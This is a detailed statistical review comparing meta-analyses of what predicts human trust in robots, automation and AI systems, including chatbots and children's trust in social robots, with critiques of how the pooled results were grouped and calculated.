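In the 2011 meta-analysis, human factors had little measurable relation to trust in robots, but in the 2021 one, some were significantly related to it. The difference could be due to more studies, new research questions or changes in the robots, each of which would produce a different pattern of results.

| Cause of the change | Old and new studies of the same factor | Average for the whole category |
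|---|---|---|
| More studies | agree | stays about the same, with a narrower interval |
| New questions | agree | moves, because the mix of factors is different |
| New robots | disagree | moves |

More studies can make a factor significant even if its average correlation stays the same. The 2011 correlation for human factors, based on seven studies, was 0.09, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.19. With four times as many studies and the same average and spread, the interval would shrink to about 0.04 to 0.14, making the correlation clearly significant but no stronger.

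The research questions changed. *Evolving Trust in Robots* cites experiments on faulty robots, blame, a robot's gaze, expressive lights and how easily people can read a robot's movements. The 2011 data contained no effect labelled "failure rate". Adding failures to the robot category could raise its average effect even if people react to failures exactly as they did in 2005.

Researchers would have to compare old and new studies of a single factor, measured the same way, to show that the robots made the difference. That would still leave some doubt, because the participants changed too, and many more of them had met a robot by 2020. The cleanest test would be to repeat an old experiment with both an old robot and a new one.

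Overlap between the two pools makes any real change harder to see. If seven old studies average 0.09 and 21 new ones average 0.25, the updated average is 0.21 when each study counts equally. The published averages would then differ by only 0.12, although the new studies average 0.16 higher than the old ones.

### Experiments published after 2010

McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues (2024), in *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, avoided this problem. To follow up the 2011 analysis, which covered papers up to 2010, they searched only for papers from January 2011 to June 2020. They screened 5,309 records and shortlisted 85 articles, but only 21 reported enough statistics to use. If researchers report their statistics less fully when an experiment finds no effect, the remaining studies will exaggerate the average effect.

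The 21 studies provided 36 experimental effects, with an average g of 0.36 (interval 0.13 to 0.59). The effects varied so much that the true effect in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.74 and 1.45. When McKenna and colleagues removed four extreme effects, the average fell to 0.33 and its interval narrowed to between 0.19 and 0.46.

Much of the apparent halving of the effects since 2011 may come from how the 2011 team calculated their average for experiments, which was 0.71. When each study counts equally, the 2011 effects average only 0.47, which is not far above the newer result.

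Both averages also mix very different comparisons. One experiment in the newer pool compared a robot with a tablet computer, and another compared teammates with good and bad reputations. A positive average mostly means that changes researchers expected to help did help. The choice of comparison can matter a great deal. De Winter, Dodou and colleagues (2025) pooled studies of educational robots that measured learning, not trust, and found that the robots improved it by 0.75 standard deviations compared with no intervention, but by only 0.31 compared with human teachers.

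### Vulnerability

Most definitions of trust require the trustor to be vulnerable, but McKenna and colleagues found that robot researchers had seldom studied vulnerability directly. McKenna's team sorted the experiments by what the participant stood to lose and averaged the effects in each group, leaving out the four extreme ones.

| Source of vulnerability | Studies | Mean g | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
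| Relying on a robot that may not be competent | 7 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Giving a robot personal information | 4 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Risking money in an economic game | 5 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Being close to a large, heavy robot | 3 | 0.13 | 0.29 |

Only the average for relying on the robot differs significantly from zero. The team conclude from this that researchers who want to build trust should concentrate on robot performance, and that trust is hard to earn when a robot is large or asks for personal information. The data don't support this ranking, because the team found no significant difference among the four groups (p = 0.53), and the average for large robots is so uncertain that the true value could be as high as 0.7.

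That average also depends on the decision to remove extreme results. Two of the four discarded effects, −0.59 and −0.99, came from one experiment with a home-assistance robot. The plain average for large robots is 0.07 without them and −0.27 with them.

A more basic problem with the "performance" group is that, once the extreme effect is removed, none of the remaining effects comes from an experiment that varied how well the robot worked. The team's list of data contains twelve such effects, though their table of results gives 15. In these experiments, the researchers changed the robot's gaze or voice, had it make vulnerable comments, replaced a tablet or a voice with a robot, or varied how much information people received. The discarded effect, 3.03, came from the only experiment in the group that compared a better algorithm with a worse one.

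People in these experiments had to depend on a robot's performance, but their trust rose mostly because of its manner and appearance. Under the three-part scheme, most of this is evidence about attributes. McKenna and colleagues partly acknowledge this in their discussion when they call it unsurprising that more humanlike features raised trust. But they also cite the result as evidence that reliability matters, although none of the twelve effects measures reliability.

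Other meta-analyses have found that humanlike features raise trust in robots. Xu (2023) pooled studies of robots' social cues and found a small effect overall, but medium to large effects for facial expressions and movement. *Talking body* (2024) cites another meta-analysis of 78 studies and about 6,000 participants, which found that making robots more humanlike had a medium positive effect on trust. These results fit the average effect of 0.47 for attributes in the 2011 experiments. The 2011 correlation of 0.03 for attributes now looks like the exception, and it depended heavily on one dissertation.

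### Children and two kinds of trust

A humanlike manner may help build some kinds of trust but not others. In *A Meta-analysis on Children's Trust in Social Robots*, Stower, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2021) separate social trust, the belief that a robot will keep its word, from competency trust, the belief that it is capable and reliable. They argue that social trust usually doesn't apply to machines such as self-driving cars. If so, a single "trust" score covers more for a sociable robot than for a cockpit alarm, and the antecedents could differ for that reason alone.

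Researchers in these studies often measured social trust by whether children told the robot about themselves or would share a secret with it. For competency trust, they might ask whether the robot was helpful, or see whether children accepted the name it gave an unfamiliar object. Stower and colleagues found 20 usable studies with 52 effects, of which 20 concerned social trust, 19 competency trust and 13 liking or friendship. The children were 3 to 17 years old, averaging about 8, and a typical session lasted 17 minutes. There were too few studies of child or context factors to pool, so the analysis covers only robot factors.

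For each experiment, the team compared the more humanlike version of the robot with the more mechanical one. If an experiment compared a robot with a person, the team counted the person as the humanlike version. Being humanlike raised social trust by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not significant, and lowered liking by 0.54 standard deviations, which was significant.

For competency trust, the sign of the average effect depended on the statistical model, so the results can't support a conclusion in either direction. Analysed alone, the effects averaged 0.17, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.41. When Stower and colleagues analysed the same effects in a joint model with social trust, the average was −0.26, with an interval from −0.45 to −0.07. They report the negative result as tentative evidence that children have less confidence in the abilities of humanlike robots, perhaps because such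 robots raise expectations that they can't meet.

The studies were also very small. The team calculated that a typical experiment on social trust had about an 11% chance of detecting an effect of the average size, and that a reliable test would need 491 children in each group. The actual groups averaged about 34.

### Do errors raise children's trust?

In the analysis, children had more competency trust in robots that made mistakes, by 1.80 standard deviations, which is the opposite of the most dependable finding about adults. However, this estimate is based on three effects from two studies, and in the joint model it falls to 0.20, with an interval that includes zero.

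The two studies' results don't seem to support a large positive average. According to Stower and colleagues, Geiskkovitch and colleagues found no consistent difference between reliable and unreliable robots. Weiss and colleagues had a robot give children a hint during a game in a shopping mall, and its credibility dropped significantly when the hint turned out to be wrong. Someone may have entered an effect with the wrong sign, which is easy to do here because the meta-analysis team counted the robot that made errors as the more humanlike one.

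Newer experiments also suggest that errors lower children's trust. Li and Yow (2024), in *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant*, showed 120 Singaporean children aged three to five either a robot or an adult who named familiar objects correctly or incorrectly, then tested whether the children would accept the same informant's names for new objects. The children trusted accurate robots about as much as accurate adults. Older children distrusted inaccurate robots and inaccurate adults equally, but younger children trusted the inaccurate adult more than the inaccurate robot.

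*Living in a digital ecology* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Three- and four-year-olds trusted or distrusted robots according to their past accuracy, but tended to trust even people who had been wrong. PsyPost's *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* describes an online experiment in which 111 children aged three to six sided with a robot over a person when both had been reliable and then disagreed. At least for young children, reliability seems to matter more for trust in robots than for trust in people.

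## AI systems: pooled results from 2021 to 2025

In *Human Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Glikson and Woolley reviewed the research without pooling it and argued that trust develops differently in robotic AI, in virtual AI such as chatbots and avatars, and in embedded AI. They considered factors including reliability, transparency, humanlike qualities and tangibility (whether people can see or touch the AI). As Yu summarises the review, unreliable results reduce trust in AI, perhaps more for embedded AI than for robots. If so, a wrong figure from tax software would reduce trust more than a comparable mistake by a robot.

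### Kaplan and colleagues' 65 articles

Kaplan, Kessler, Brill and Hancock published *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* online in 2021 and in print in 2023. They sorted antecedents with the three-part scheme and compared chatbots with the other kinds of AI in their pool. In the 2021 workshop talk, Hancock said that an article had to come from a peer-reviewed journal or conference, treat trust in AI as an outcome and report enough statistics for an effect size. The team also excluded children and vulnerable groups such as medical patients, so their results don't cover patients' trust in diagnostic systems.

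*Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (2024), a paper on managing trust in teams of people and AI, summarises the main findings. Human and context factors both predicted trust in AI, unlike in the 2011 robot study. The machine factors that mattered included performance, reliability, humanlike qualities, human-centred language and behaviour people saw as transparent. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) adds that the human factors had small effects overall, and that the known antecedents predicted trust least well for chatbots, all of which predated ChatGPT.

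Some of the change in human factors since 2011 may come from how the factors were grouped. A 2024 review, *Trust in AI: Progress, Challenges, and Future Directions*, lists culture among the significant human factors, apparently based on this meta-analysis. The 2011 scheme had put culture in the environment group. If Kaplan and colleagues moved it to the human group, that group would have looked stronger even if people trusted AI for the same reasons as robots.

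In 2021, Hancock, one of the four authors, called the rigorous research on trust in AI "threadbare" and thought that context and human-AI teamwork had received the least attention.

### Yu's larger pool

Yu's 2025 thesis covers 104 articles containing 120 studies and 592 effects. The search ended in April 2023, so the results don't cover generative AI such as ChatGPT. Yu excluded 67 articles, nearly four in ten of those that met the other conditions, because they didn't report a usable effect size.

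The search terms largely determined which machines entered the pool. Yu paired "trust" with terms such as "AI", "machine learning", "expert system" and "intelligent agent", but not with "robot", "chatbot" or "algorithm". The search could easily have missed a robot study that did not describe the robot as intelligent. It could also have included older technology, because expert systems typically work by if-then rules. Yu defines AI as able to learn and excludes algorithms that only follow rules, so many expert systems are conventional automation by the thesis's own definition.

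Yu sorted the antecedents into four groups, distinguishing the task from the wider context, and treated beliefs about the AI's trustworthiness separately. The table shows the main results.

| Group | Antecedent | Studies | People | ρ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Information quality | 23 | 4,566 | 0.37 | 0.26 to 0.48 |
| Machine | Anthropomorphism (seeming human) | 27 | 10,816 | 0.32 | 0.22 to 0.42 |
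| Machine | Interaction quality | 11 | 2,293 | 0.31 | 0.10 to 0.53 |
| Machine | Transparency | 66 | 13,268 | 0.26 | 0.21 to 0.31 |
| Machine | Performance | 68 | 24,906 | 0.24 | 0.18 to 0.30 |
| Human | Attitude to technology | 8 | 2,603 | 0.65 | 0.37 to 0.93 |
| Human | Attitude to AI | 20 | 6,775 | 0.25 | 0.13 to 0.36 |
| Human | General propensity to trust | 12 | 3,413 | 0.25 | 0.09 to 0.41 |
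| Human | Experience with AI | 24 | 6,924 | 0.20 | 0.09 to 0.31 |
| Human | Age | 22 | 5,686 | −0.01 | −0.07 to 0.04 |
| Task | Risk | 18 | 10,779 | 0.03 | −0.07 to 0.13 |
| Context | Social influence | 9 | 3,497 | 0.57 | 0.49 to 0.65 |
| Trustworthiness | Perceived ability | 8 | 2,389 | 0.70 | 0.61 to 0.79 |
| Trustworthiness | Perceived benevolence | 6 | 759 | 0.27 | 0.13 to 0.41 |
| Trustworthiness | Perceived integrity | 12 | 2,623 | 0.20 | 0.06 to 0.34 |

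Performance has the lowest average correlation with trust of the five machine factors. But all five intervals include the values from 0.26 to 0.30, so the true averages could be the same.

The results also vary a lot between studies. Yu reports an 80% credibility interval for each factor, which estimates the range that contains its true correlation with trust in 80% of settings. For performance, the interval runs from −0.09 to 0.56, so better performance may be among the strongest predictors of trust in some settings and not be associated with higher trust in others.

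Performance and information quality are also hard to separate. Yu lists accuracy as an example of performance and preciseness as an example of information quality. A diagnostic program produces only information, so a researcher could reasonably record a vague or mistaken diagnosis under either heading. If some of the strongest results about accurate advice were recorded under information quality instead, the average for performance would fall.

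### Why perceived ability and performance diverge

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, whose 1995 definition of trust Yu adopts, proposed that people trust someone because they believe that person has the necessary skills (ability), wants to do them good (benevolence) and keeps to principles they accept (integrity).

Perceived ability correlates with trust at 0.70, but performance correlates at only 0.24. Squaring these figures shows that they account for about 49% and 6% of the variation in trust. The gap is puzzling at first, since an AI's ability is how well it performs.

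In studies of perceived ability, such as Daly's command-post study, the same person typically rates both the machine and their trust in it. Questions about ability and trust also overlap. One of Yu's example trust questions is whether the AI approaches its task "with professionalism and dedication", which is close to asking whether it is good at its job.

Yu's performance category is more mixed, combining ratings of how useful an AI seems with experiments in which the researchers set its accuracy. The 38 correlational studies average 0.36, and the 29 experimental ones average 0.15. Yu calls this difference significant because the intervals around the two averages do not overlap, but a direct test found no significant difference (F = 0.27). Yu's averages give more weight to larger studies, so a few large ones may have produced the difference.

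An AI's accuracy can affect trust only if people notice it. Suppose accuracy works entirely through people's beliefs about ability, and that all the relations are straight lines. Then

correlation of accuracy with trust = correlation of accuracy with perceived ability × correlation of perceived ability with trust

If the left side is 0.15 and the last term is 0.70, accuracy and perceived ability correlate at only about 0.21. If overlapping questions inflated the 0.70 and the true figure is 0.50, the correlation rises to 0.30. Either way, perceived ability would be fairly weakly related to the AI's actual accuracy.

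That is quite plausible for a short experiment in which participants see a few recommendations and may never learn which were right. A helicopter pilot can often check an alarm against other instruments, but might not discover for months, if ever, that a chatbot had misread a letter from the tax office.

The experiments may also have compared systems that did not differ much in performance. The experimental correlation of 0.15 converts to a difference in trust of about 0.30 standard deviations. By Pustejovsky's formula, the correlation of 0.36 from the correlational studies would produce the same difference if the better and worse systems were about 0.8 standard deviations apart in performance.

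The correction for measurement error explains very little. Yu used the standard formula

ρ = r / √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

where a reliability of 1 means a measure without error. An experimental condition counts as 1, because the researcher sets it, while questionnaires usually score lower. The correction therefore raises questionnaire correlations more. But it moved perceived ability only from 0.64 to 0.70 and performance from 0.23 to 0.24, so most of the gap was there already.

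How researchers measured trust matters more. Yu's figures for perceived ability all concern trust as an attitude, so they are most fairly compared with the 42 performance studies that also measured an attitude, which average 0.28. The 13 that measured behaviour, such as following the AI's advice, average 0.14. Attitudes and behaviour correlate at only 0.26. If perceived ability affected behaviour only through attitudes, its correlation with behaviour would be about 0.18 (0.70 × 0.26).

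People can also trust an AI that is wrong. Across four studies that Yu pooled from two articles, trust correlated at −0.38 with people's own task performance. In one of them, by Bucinca and colleagues, participants planned meals with an AI's help. Those who trusted the AI more followed more of its incorrect predictions and did worse.

### Benevolence and integrity

The correlations for benevolence (0.27) and integrity (0.20) are much lower than the correlation for ability. Many people may see little point in asking whether software means well. In 2011, McKnight and colleagues adapted the three beliefs to technology by replacing them with functionality, helpfulness and reliability, none of which requires a machine to have motives.

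Measures of integrity also overlap with measures of trust. One of Yu's sample questions about integrity is whether the AI "is truthful in its dealing with me", and a sample question about trust is whether the system "is truthful in its dealings with me". One study could therefore count answers to practically the same question as an antecedent of trust, while another could count them as trust.

However, similar questions alone probably do not explain ability's correlation of 0.70, because they should also have raised integrity's correlation well above 0.20. People probably trust an AI largely because they think it is capable, although the size of that relation is uncertain.

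Researchers still disagree about whether these beliefs come before trust. *Beyond Risk Reduction* (2026), a survey in China, treats competence, benevolence and integrity as dimensions of trust and uses them to predict how people see AI's benefits and risks. Respondents who rated AI as more benevolent perceived clearly less risk, while competence and integrity had no significant relation to perceived risk. Those who rated AI as more competent saw more benefits. Benevolence may therefore matter most where people fear that an AI could harm them, and an average across all tasks would hide this.

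These beliefs are also hard to place in the three-part scheme. Perceived ability is a person's opinion of a machine, so it could count as a human factor or a machine factor. Putting it in either group would greatly change that group's average.

### Attitudes and other people's opinions

Among the human factors, attitude to technology has the highest correlation with trust in AI, at 0.65. It includes measures such as attachment to technology and willingness to try new things. Attitude to AI has a correlation of only 0.25. It would be strange if people's attitude to technology in general predicted their trust in an AI system far better than their attitude to AI did.

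The difference more likely comes from the studies than from the attitudes. Only eight studies measured attitude to technology, and their results vary so widely that the credibility interval runs from 0.18 to 1.11, past the maximum possible correlation of 1. The category for attitude to AI also combines very different measures, including acceptance of AI, the threat people see in it and general trust in AI. General trust in AI is hardly a separate antecedent, since using it means predicting trust in a particular AI from trust in AI overall.

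A single study can change a human factor's rank. Across six studies, people's emotions towards AI correlated with their trust at 0.34, but removing one outlying study lowers the correlation to 0.07.

Age appears to make no difference to trust in AI on average, but the estimates varied with what researchers measured. Older people expressed slightly less trust than younger people (−0.06) but showed somewhat more in their behaviour (0.13). Women expressed slightly more trust than men (0.09) but showed slightly less in their behaviour (−0.03). Neither difference between attitudes and behaviour was significant in Yu's direct tests, so these results are only a reason to measure both.

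Social influence, the belief that people who matter to you think you should use the AI, has a pooled association with trust of 0.57. Results were unusually consistent across the nine studies, with a credibility interval from 0.44 to 0.71. The causal direction is less clear, because people who trust an AI may assume that their friends approve of it. Yu cites some evidence of real influence from Erengin and colleagues, who found that employees' trust in an AI teammate depended partly on how much a trustworthy human teammate trusted it.

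Social influence is also the only context factor with enough studies for Yu to discuss. Leadership, company culture and regulation each had fewer than three. A high average for context would therefore be evidence only about social influence. Yu defines similarity between the person and the AI as a context factor but reports it as a task factor, with an average of 0.46 across four studies.

### Robotic, virtual and embedded AI

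Yu's comparison of the three forms comes closest to a test of Glikson and Woolley's argument. Three antecedents gave clearly different results.

| Antecedent | Form of AI | Studies | People | ρ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude to AI | Robotic | 3 | 213 | 0.77 | 0.30 to 1.23 |
| Attitude to AI | Virtual | 8 | 3,644 | 0.28 | 0.06 to 0.50 |
| Attitude to AI | Embedded | 8 | 2,672 | 0.12 | 0.01 to 0.24 |
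| Experience with AI | Virtual | 6 | 2,451 | 0.39 | 0.09 to 0.70 |
| Experience with AI | Embedded | 17 | 4,075 | 0.09 | −0.01 to 0.19 |
| Age | Virtual | 3 | 1,024 | 0.15 | −0.17 to 0.47 |
| Age | Embedded | 15 | 3,560 | −0.06 | −0.11 to −0.01 |

The figure of 0.77 for robotic AI comes from three studies with 213 people in total. With so few studies, a 95% interval has to extend more than four standard errors on each side of the average, compared with about two for a large pool. The interval for robotic AI therefore runs from 0.30 to 1.23, an impossible value. It overlaps with the interval for virtual AI but not with the one for embedded AI. This suggests that attitudes matter more for robots than for embedded software, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

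All three antecedents in the table are human factors, whereas Glikson and Woolley's prediction about reliability concerned the machine. Yu does not report a meaningful difference between forms for performance, either because the forms did not differ or because there were too few robot studies to tell. The comparison supports the idea that form matters, but not the prediction that errors do more damage to trust in embedded AI.

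The differences between forms of AI may be partly an effect of study method. Experience with AI correlates with trust at 0.39 for virtual AI and 0.09 for embedded AI. When the same studies are sorted by design, the correlation is 0.47 in five correlational studies and 0.09 in 19 experiments. (Yu gives the experimental figure as 0.25 in one passage, which seems to be copied from the result for transparency.) If researchers mostly study chatbots with surveys and embedded software with experiments, the gap between the two forms could largely reflect the methods used.

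The published numbers fit that explanation well. If all five correlational studies, with 2,073 people, concerned virtual AI, the sixth virtual study would have had 378 people. For the virtual average to be 0.39, that study's correlation would have to be about −0.05, an ordinary result for an experiment in this pool. This doesn't prove that the two splits coincide, but researchers could check by comparing virtual and embedded AI within experiments only.

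Yu's results also seem to conflict with those of Kaplan and colleagues, who found the weakest effects for chatbots. Chatbots are virtual AI, but Yu found that attitude and experience were both less strongly related to trust in embedded AI than in virtual AI. The two analyses may have averaged different antecedents, and Yu's pool includes two more years of research. But Yu found that most effects did not vary significantly with publication year, so newer systems alone probably don't explain the conflict.

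### Explanations

Many AI systems reach their results in ways users can't follow, and designers often hope that explanations will increase trust in these systems. In *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) pooled 90 studies from 2017 to 2024, mostly of non-generative AI. The average correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196 (0.194 in another passage), equivalent to a difference of about 0.40 standard deviations. Explainability accounted for under 4% of the variation in trust. Atf and Lewis call the relation moderate in their abstract and weak in their results. By the convention Hancock and colleagues used for robots, it is between small and medium.

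About 78% of the variation between the studies' results reflected real differences rather than chance. Such differences make sense because an explanation can show that an AI considered the right evidence or that it relied on something irrelevant. Trust should fall in the second case, so the average may be modest partly because some explanations correctly lowered trust in bad systems.

Atf and Lewis's definition of trust covers both "Trust Empowerment" and "Trust Enforcement", terms they take from Dwyer. Trust enforcement means presenting selected information to create a certain image. Because the definition doesn't separate the two, a firm that shows only its AI's successes and one that lets users see the AI's mistakes could both contribute to the same average.

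Yu's estimate for transparency, 0.26, is somewhat higher. It comes mainly from 61 experiments, which average 0.25, so it depends less on people's overall impressions than most of Yu's other figures. Yu divides transparency into four aspects: how much an AI discloses about its reasoning, and whether its information is accurate, clear and suited to the user. An experiment that adds a long technical explanation increases disclosure but may make the information less clear.

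Yu also counts people's ability to understand an AI's output as a human factor, and gives explainability as one example. This ability has a correlation of 0.51 with trust, but that estimate comes from three studies with only 410 people, and the interval includes zero. The difference between 0.26 and 0.51 could mean that explanations help mainly when people understand them. It could also be another case where a person's own impression correlates with trust more strongly than anything the researcher changed.

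### Conversational assistants

*A Meta-Analysis of Key Influencing Factors and Their Effects on User Trust* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pooled 65 papers on assistants that converse in text or speech, with 44,803 participants in total. The literature search ran until July 2024 and included the terms "generative AI" and "chatbot".

| Antecedent | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|
| Social influence | 0.445 |
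| Social presence (a sense of being with someone) | 0.440 |
| Product performance | 0.430 |
| Perceived usefulness | 0.421 |
| Perceived ease of use | 0.315 |
| Anthropomorphism | 0.281 |
| Perceived risk | −0.344 |

Many of the studies Zhang and colleagues pooled measured users' opinions and fitted statistical models to them, so Yu's correlational studies, which average 0.36, are a better comparison than Yu's whole pool, where performance averaged 0.24. Performance looks much more important here than in Yu's whole pool, but much of the difference disappears when the comparison is limited to the correlational studies. Conversational assistants may still depend more on performance than other AI, but these figures are not enough to show that.

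Some of Zhang and colleagues' correlations are estimates. When a paper reported only a standardised regression coefficient, β, which describes a factor's relation to trust after allowing for other factors, they converted it like this:

- r = 0.98β + 0.05, if β is zero or positive
- r = 0.98β − 0.05, if β is negative

The formula moves small results away from zero. A β of 0.01 becomes a correlation of about 0.06, and a β of −0.01 becomes about −0.06, although the two β values are practically the same. The effect on an average of 0.43 is modest, but the formula could make a factor with no real effect look weakly important if most of its coefficients happened to be slightly positive.

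The biggest disagreement with Yu concerns risk. Yu found practically no relation between a task's risk and trust (0.03), while Zhang and colleagues found that perceived risk went with clearly lower trust. They seem to mean different things by risk. Yu's category includes the amount at stake and the consequences of an error, which depend on the task. Zhang and colleagues discuss risks such as misuse of personal data, which depend partly on the assistant and the company behind it. A patient may trust a diagnostic system completely while knowing that a mistake could be fatal, whereas expecting a chatbot to leak private messages is already a form of distrust.

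Differences in labels also affect the results for humanlike features. Yu includes social presence, the sense of being in company, under anthropomorphism and finds an average of 0.32. Zhang and colleagues separate the two and find 0.281 for anthropomorphism and 0.440 for social presence. Social presence may therefore matter more than humanlike features themselves, though people who enjoy talking to an assistant could easily report both more social presence and more trust.

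Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the remaining variation to users' cultural background and what they use the assistant for. Their averages do not separate generative AI from older chatbots and voice assistants. In *Supporting creative agency* (2026), a survey on the use of generative AI in art education, social influence was again the strongest of five predictors of trust (β = 0.262, compared with 0.202 for expected performance). Zhang and colleagues' formula converts these coefficients to correlations of about 0.31 and 0.25, both lower than their own averages. The difference between the two coefficients is about as large as its likely error, so the survey doesn't show that social influence matters more than expected performance.

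It is also unclear whether usefulness is an antecedent of trust. In *The Role of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence*, Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues (2026) combined 40 studies in a model where usefulness increases trust, and trust makes people more willing to use AI. Choung and colleagues used the opposite order in a study of voice assistants described by Yu, with trust making the assistant seem more useful. Both could be right, since a person who trusts an assistant will ask it more questions and find more uses for it. A survey that collects ratings of trust and usefulness at the same time can't show which came first.

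## The rankings side by side

The three main meta-analyses, on robots (2011), automation (2016) and AI (2025), differ on which technology has the strongest link between machine factors and trust. The table lists correlations and experiments separately, and an asterisk marks figures corrected for measurement error.

| Type of study | Factors | Robots | Automation | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlations (r) | All | 0.26 | 0.34 | no average |
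| Correlations (r) | Machine | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.38* |
| Correlations (r) | Human | 0.09 | 0.16 | no average |
| Correlations (r) | Environment | 0.11 | too few studies | no average |
| Experiments (d or g) | All | 0.71 | 0.48 | no average |
| Experiments (d or g) | Machine | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.43* |
| Experiments (d or g) | Human | −0.02 | 0.49 | no average |
| Experiments (d or g) | Environment | 0.47 | too few studies | no average |

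Yu reports an average for each antecedent but not for whole groups, so the two AI figures are rough calculations. They combine the three machine factors that Yu splits by study design (performance, transparency and interaction quality), giving more weight to factors with more studies. For the experiments, this gives a correlation of 0.21, which converts to a d of 0.43.

For all three technologies, machine factors correlate with trust two to three times as strongly as human factors do. This is the most stable pattern in the comparison, although it doesn't appear in the automation experiments. For AI, Yu's five machine factors average 0.26 across both designs before correction, and the sixteen human factors average 0.13. The corresponding correlations are 0.24 and 0.09 for robots, and 0.41 and 0.16 for automation.

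Correcting for measurement error has little effect on the order. Hancock and colleagues describe no such correction for robots, and the abstract of *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* mentions none, so the AI figures, which are corrected, have a slight advantage. Yu assumed a reliability of 0.88 when a study did not report one for its questionnaire on trust beliefs or attitudes. If every measure in the other two pools had that reliability, the corrected correlations for machine factors would be 0.24/0.88 = 0.27 for robots and 0.41/0.88 = 0.47 for automation. Automation would still come first and robots last.

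### The order depends on the type of study

In the correlational studies, machine factors are most strongly related to trust for automation (0.41), followed by AI (0.38) and robots (0.24). In the experiments, their effect is largest for robots (0.67), followed by automation (0.53) and AI (0.43). Whether machine factors appear to matter more for trust in automation or in robots therefore depends on the type of study.

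Both results could be correct if experimenters made bigger changes to robots than to other machines. For robots, Pustejovsky's formula converts a correlation of 0.24 to a d of 0.67 only if the two groups are about 2.7 standard deviations apart on the machine factor. The corresponding gaps are 1.2 for automation and 1.0 for AI. A larger gap for robots is plausible because several experiments compared a robot in the room with one on a screen, and physical presence can hardly vary more than that. An experiment on a route planner might compare only a 10% error rate with a 30% one.

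The robots' lead in the experiments may also be an error. The effects listed in the Army report average 0.56, and they match the published average of 0.67 only if the minus sign on one study is dropped. The sign seems to have been lost, because Hancock and colleagues report a variance of 0.15 between the eight studies, and the listed effects have a variance of about 0.16 without the minus sign and 0.29 with it. With an average of 0.56, robots would be only 0.03 ahead of automation.

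AI's last place in the experiments is doubtful for a different reason. Yu's label "experimental" applies to the study as a whole, so the experimenter may not have controlled the factor in question. For example, Yu counts 19 experimental studies of people's experience with AI, but researchers can't easily assign someone years of experience, so they presumably asked participants about it during an experiment on something else. If some of the performance figures also come from ratings, the 0.43 for AI does not measure quite the same thing as the 0.67 for robots.

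### The spread between studies

The gap of 0.17 between robots and automation in the correlations looks large until one compares it with the disagreement among the robot studies. With their residual variance of 0.20, a standard deviation of about 0.447, and a normal distribution, 80% of the true correlations lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the average:

0.24 ± 1.28 × 0.447 = −0.33 to 0.81

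The gap is less than 0.4 standard deviations. If automation studies vary as much as robot studies do, a randomly chosen automation study would have a higher true correlation than a randomly chosen robot study about 61% of the time, not much more than the 50% expected if there were no gap.

The normal distribution is only a rough guide here. For robot performance, which has an average of 0.34 and a residual variance of 0.42, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 1.17, an impossible correlation. The likely reason is that Hancock and colleagues calculated the variances on another scale, Fisher's z, which stretches strong correlations so that they have no upper limit:

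z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

When each study in the Army report is weighted equally, the correlations for robot factors have a variance of about 0.10, or about 0.19 after conversion to z. The published variance, before subtracting sampling error, is 0.21, which is closer to the z figure. If the published variances are on the z scale, the 80% range for robot factors converts back to correlations from about −0.32 to 0.67. That range is somewhat narrower, but still nearly six times the gap between robots and automation.

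The published confidence interval for robot factors, 0.16 to 0.31, reflects only sampling error, so it doesn't rule out automation's 0.41. Allowing for the full variance of 0.21, the standard error is √(0.21/8), or about 0.16, and the 95% interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.62. Automation's 0.41 is well inside this wider interval. Zero is also inside it, so these eight studies alone don't establish that robot factors generally go with higher trust.

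The robot experiments agree with each other more closely, at least as published. Their residual variance of 0.08 puts 80% of the true effects between 0.31 and 1.03. Restoring the missing minus sign widens that range to between −0.04 and 1.16. The effects therefore vary far more between experiments than between robots and automation, which differ by at most 0.14 on this scale.

Yu's AI studies vary less than the robot correlations, but still a good deal. The standard deviations for the five machine factors range from 0.20 to 0.31, all larger than the 0.17 gap.

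### What else differs between the analyses

The three pools differ in several ways besides the technology, and some of those differences could create a false gap or hide a real one.

The search for robot studies stopped in 2010, when there were few experiments on robot failures. This probably made machine factors look weaker for robots than they are. The AI studies run to 2023, and the later date could have weakened machine factors for AI too. If nearly every system in a survey works well, reliability varies too little to correlate strongly with trust. But most of Yu's averages did not change significantly with publication year.

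Two of the eight studies of robot factors, the pilot survey and the command-post experiment, did not involve robots. Counting each study equally, the average is 0.37 with them and 0.25 without them. They belong in the automation pool, and moving them there would widen the gap in the correlations.

The pools also use different measures of trust. The robot data come almost entirely from questionnaires, but Yu's pool also includes behaviour, which correlates only half as strongly with AI performance as attitudes do. Including behaviour therefore makes the correlation between performance and trust look weaker for AI relative to robots.

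Participants in robot studies often met the robot in person, while most of Yu's AI studies took place online. Performance correlated with trust in AI at 0.40 in seven offline studies and at 0.21 in 51 online ones. For information quality, the correlations were 0.64 and 0.34. Neither difference was significant in a direct test, but both suggest that the online studies lowered the averages for AI. Seeing a robot drop a cup is probably more convincing evidence of bad performance than reading about an AI's error on a web page.

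The correlation between task risk and trust differed significantly by setting. It was 0.59 in three offline studies and 0.02 in 14 online ones. The offline studies had only 220 participants in total, so the 0.59 may well be too high. Still, the near-zero overall average for risk seems to reflect the online studies, where participants probably had little to lose.

Yu puts people's perception of an AI's ability in a separate category. Adding it to the machine factors would raise their uncorrected average only from 0.26 to 0.27, because just eight of the studies measured it. The result for human factors depends more on how the factors are grouped. Moving culture into the human group would strengthen that group in the robot experiments but weaken it slightly in the correlations, where two of the three results for culture are negative.

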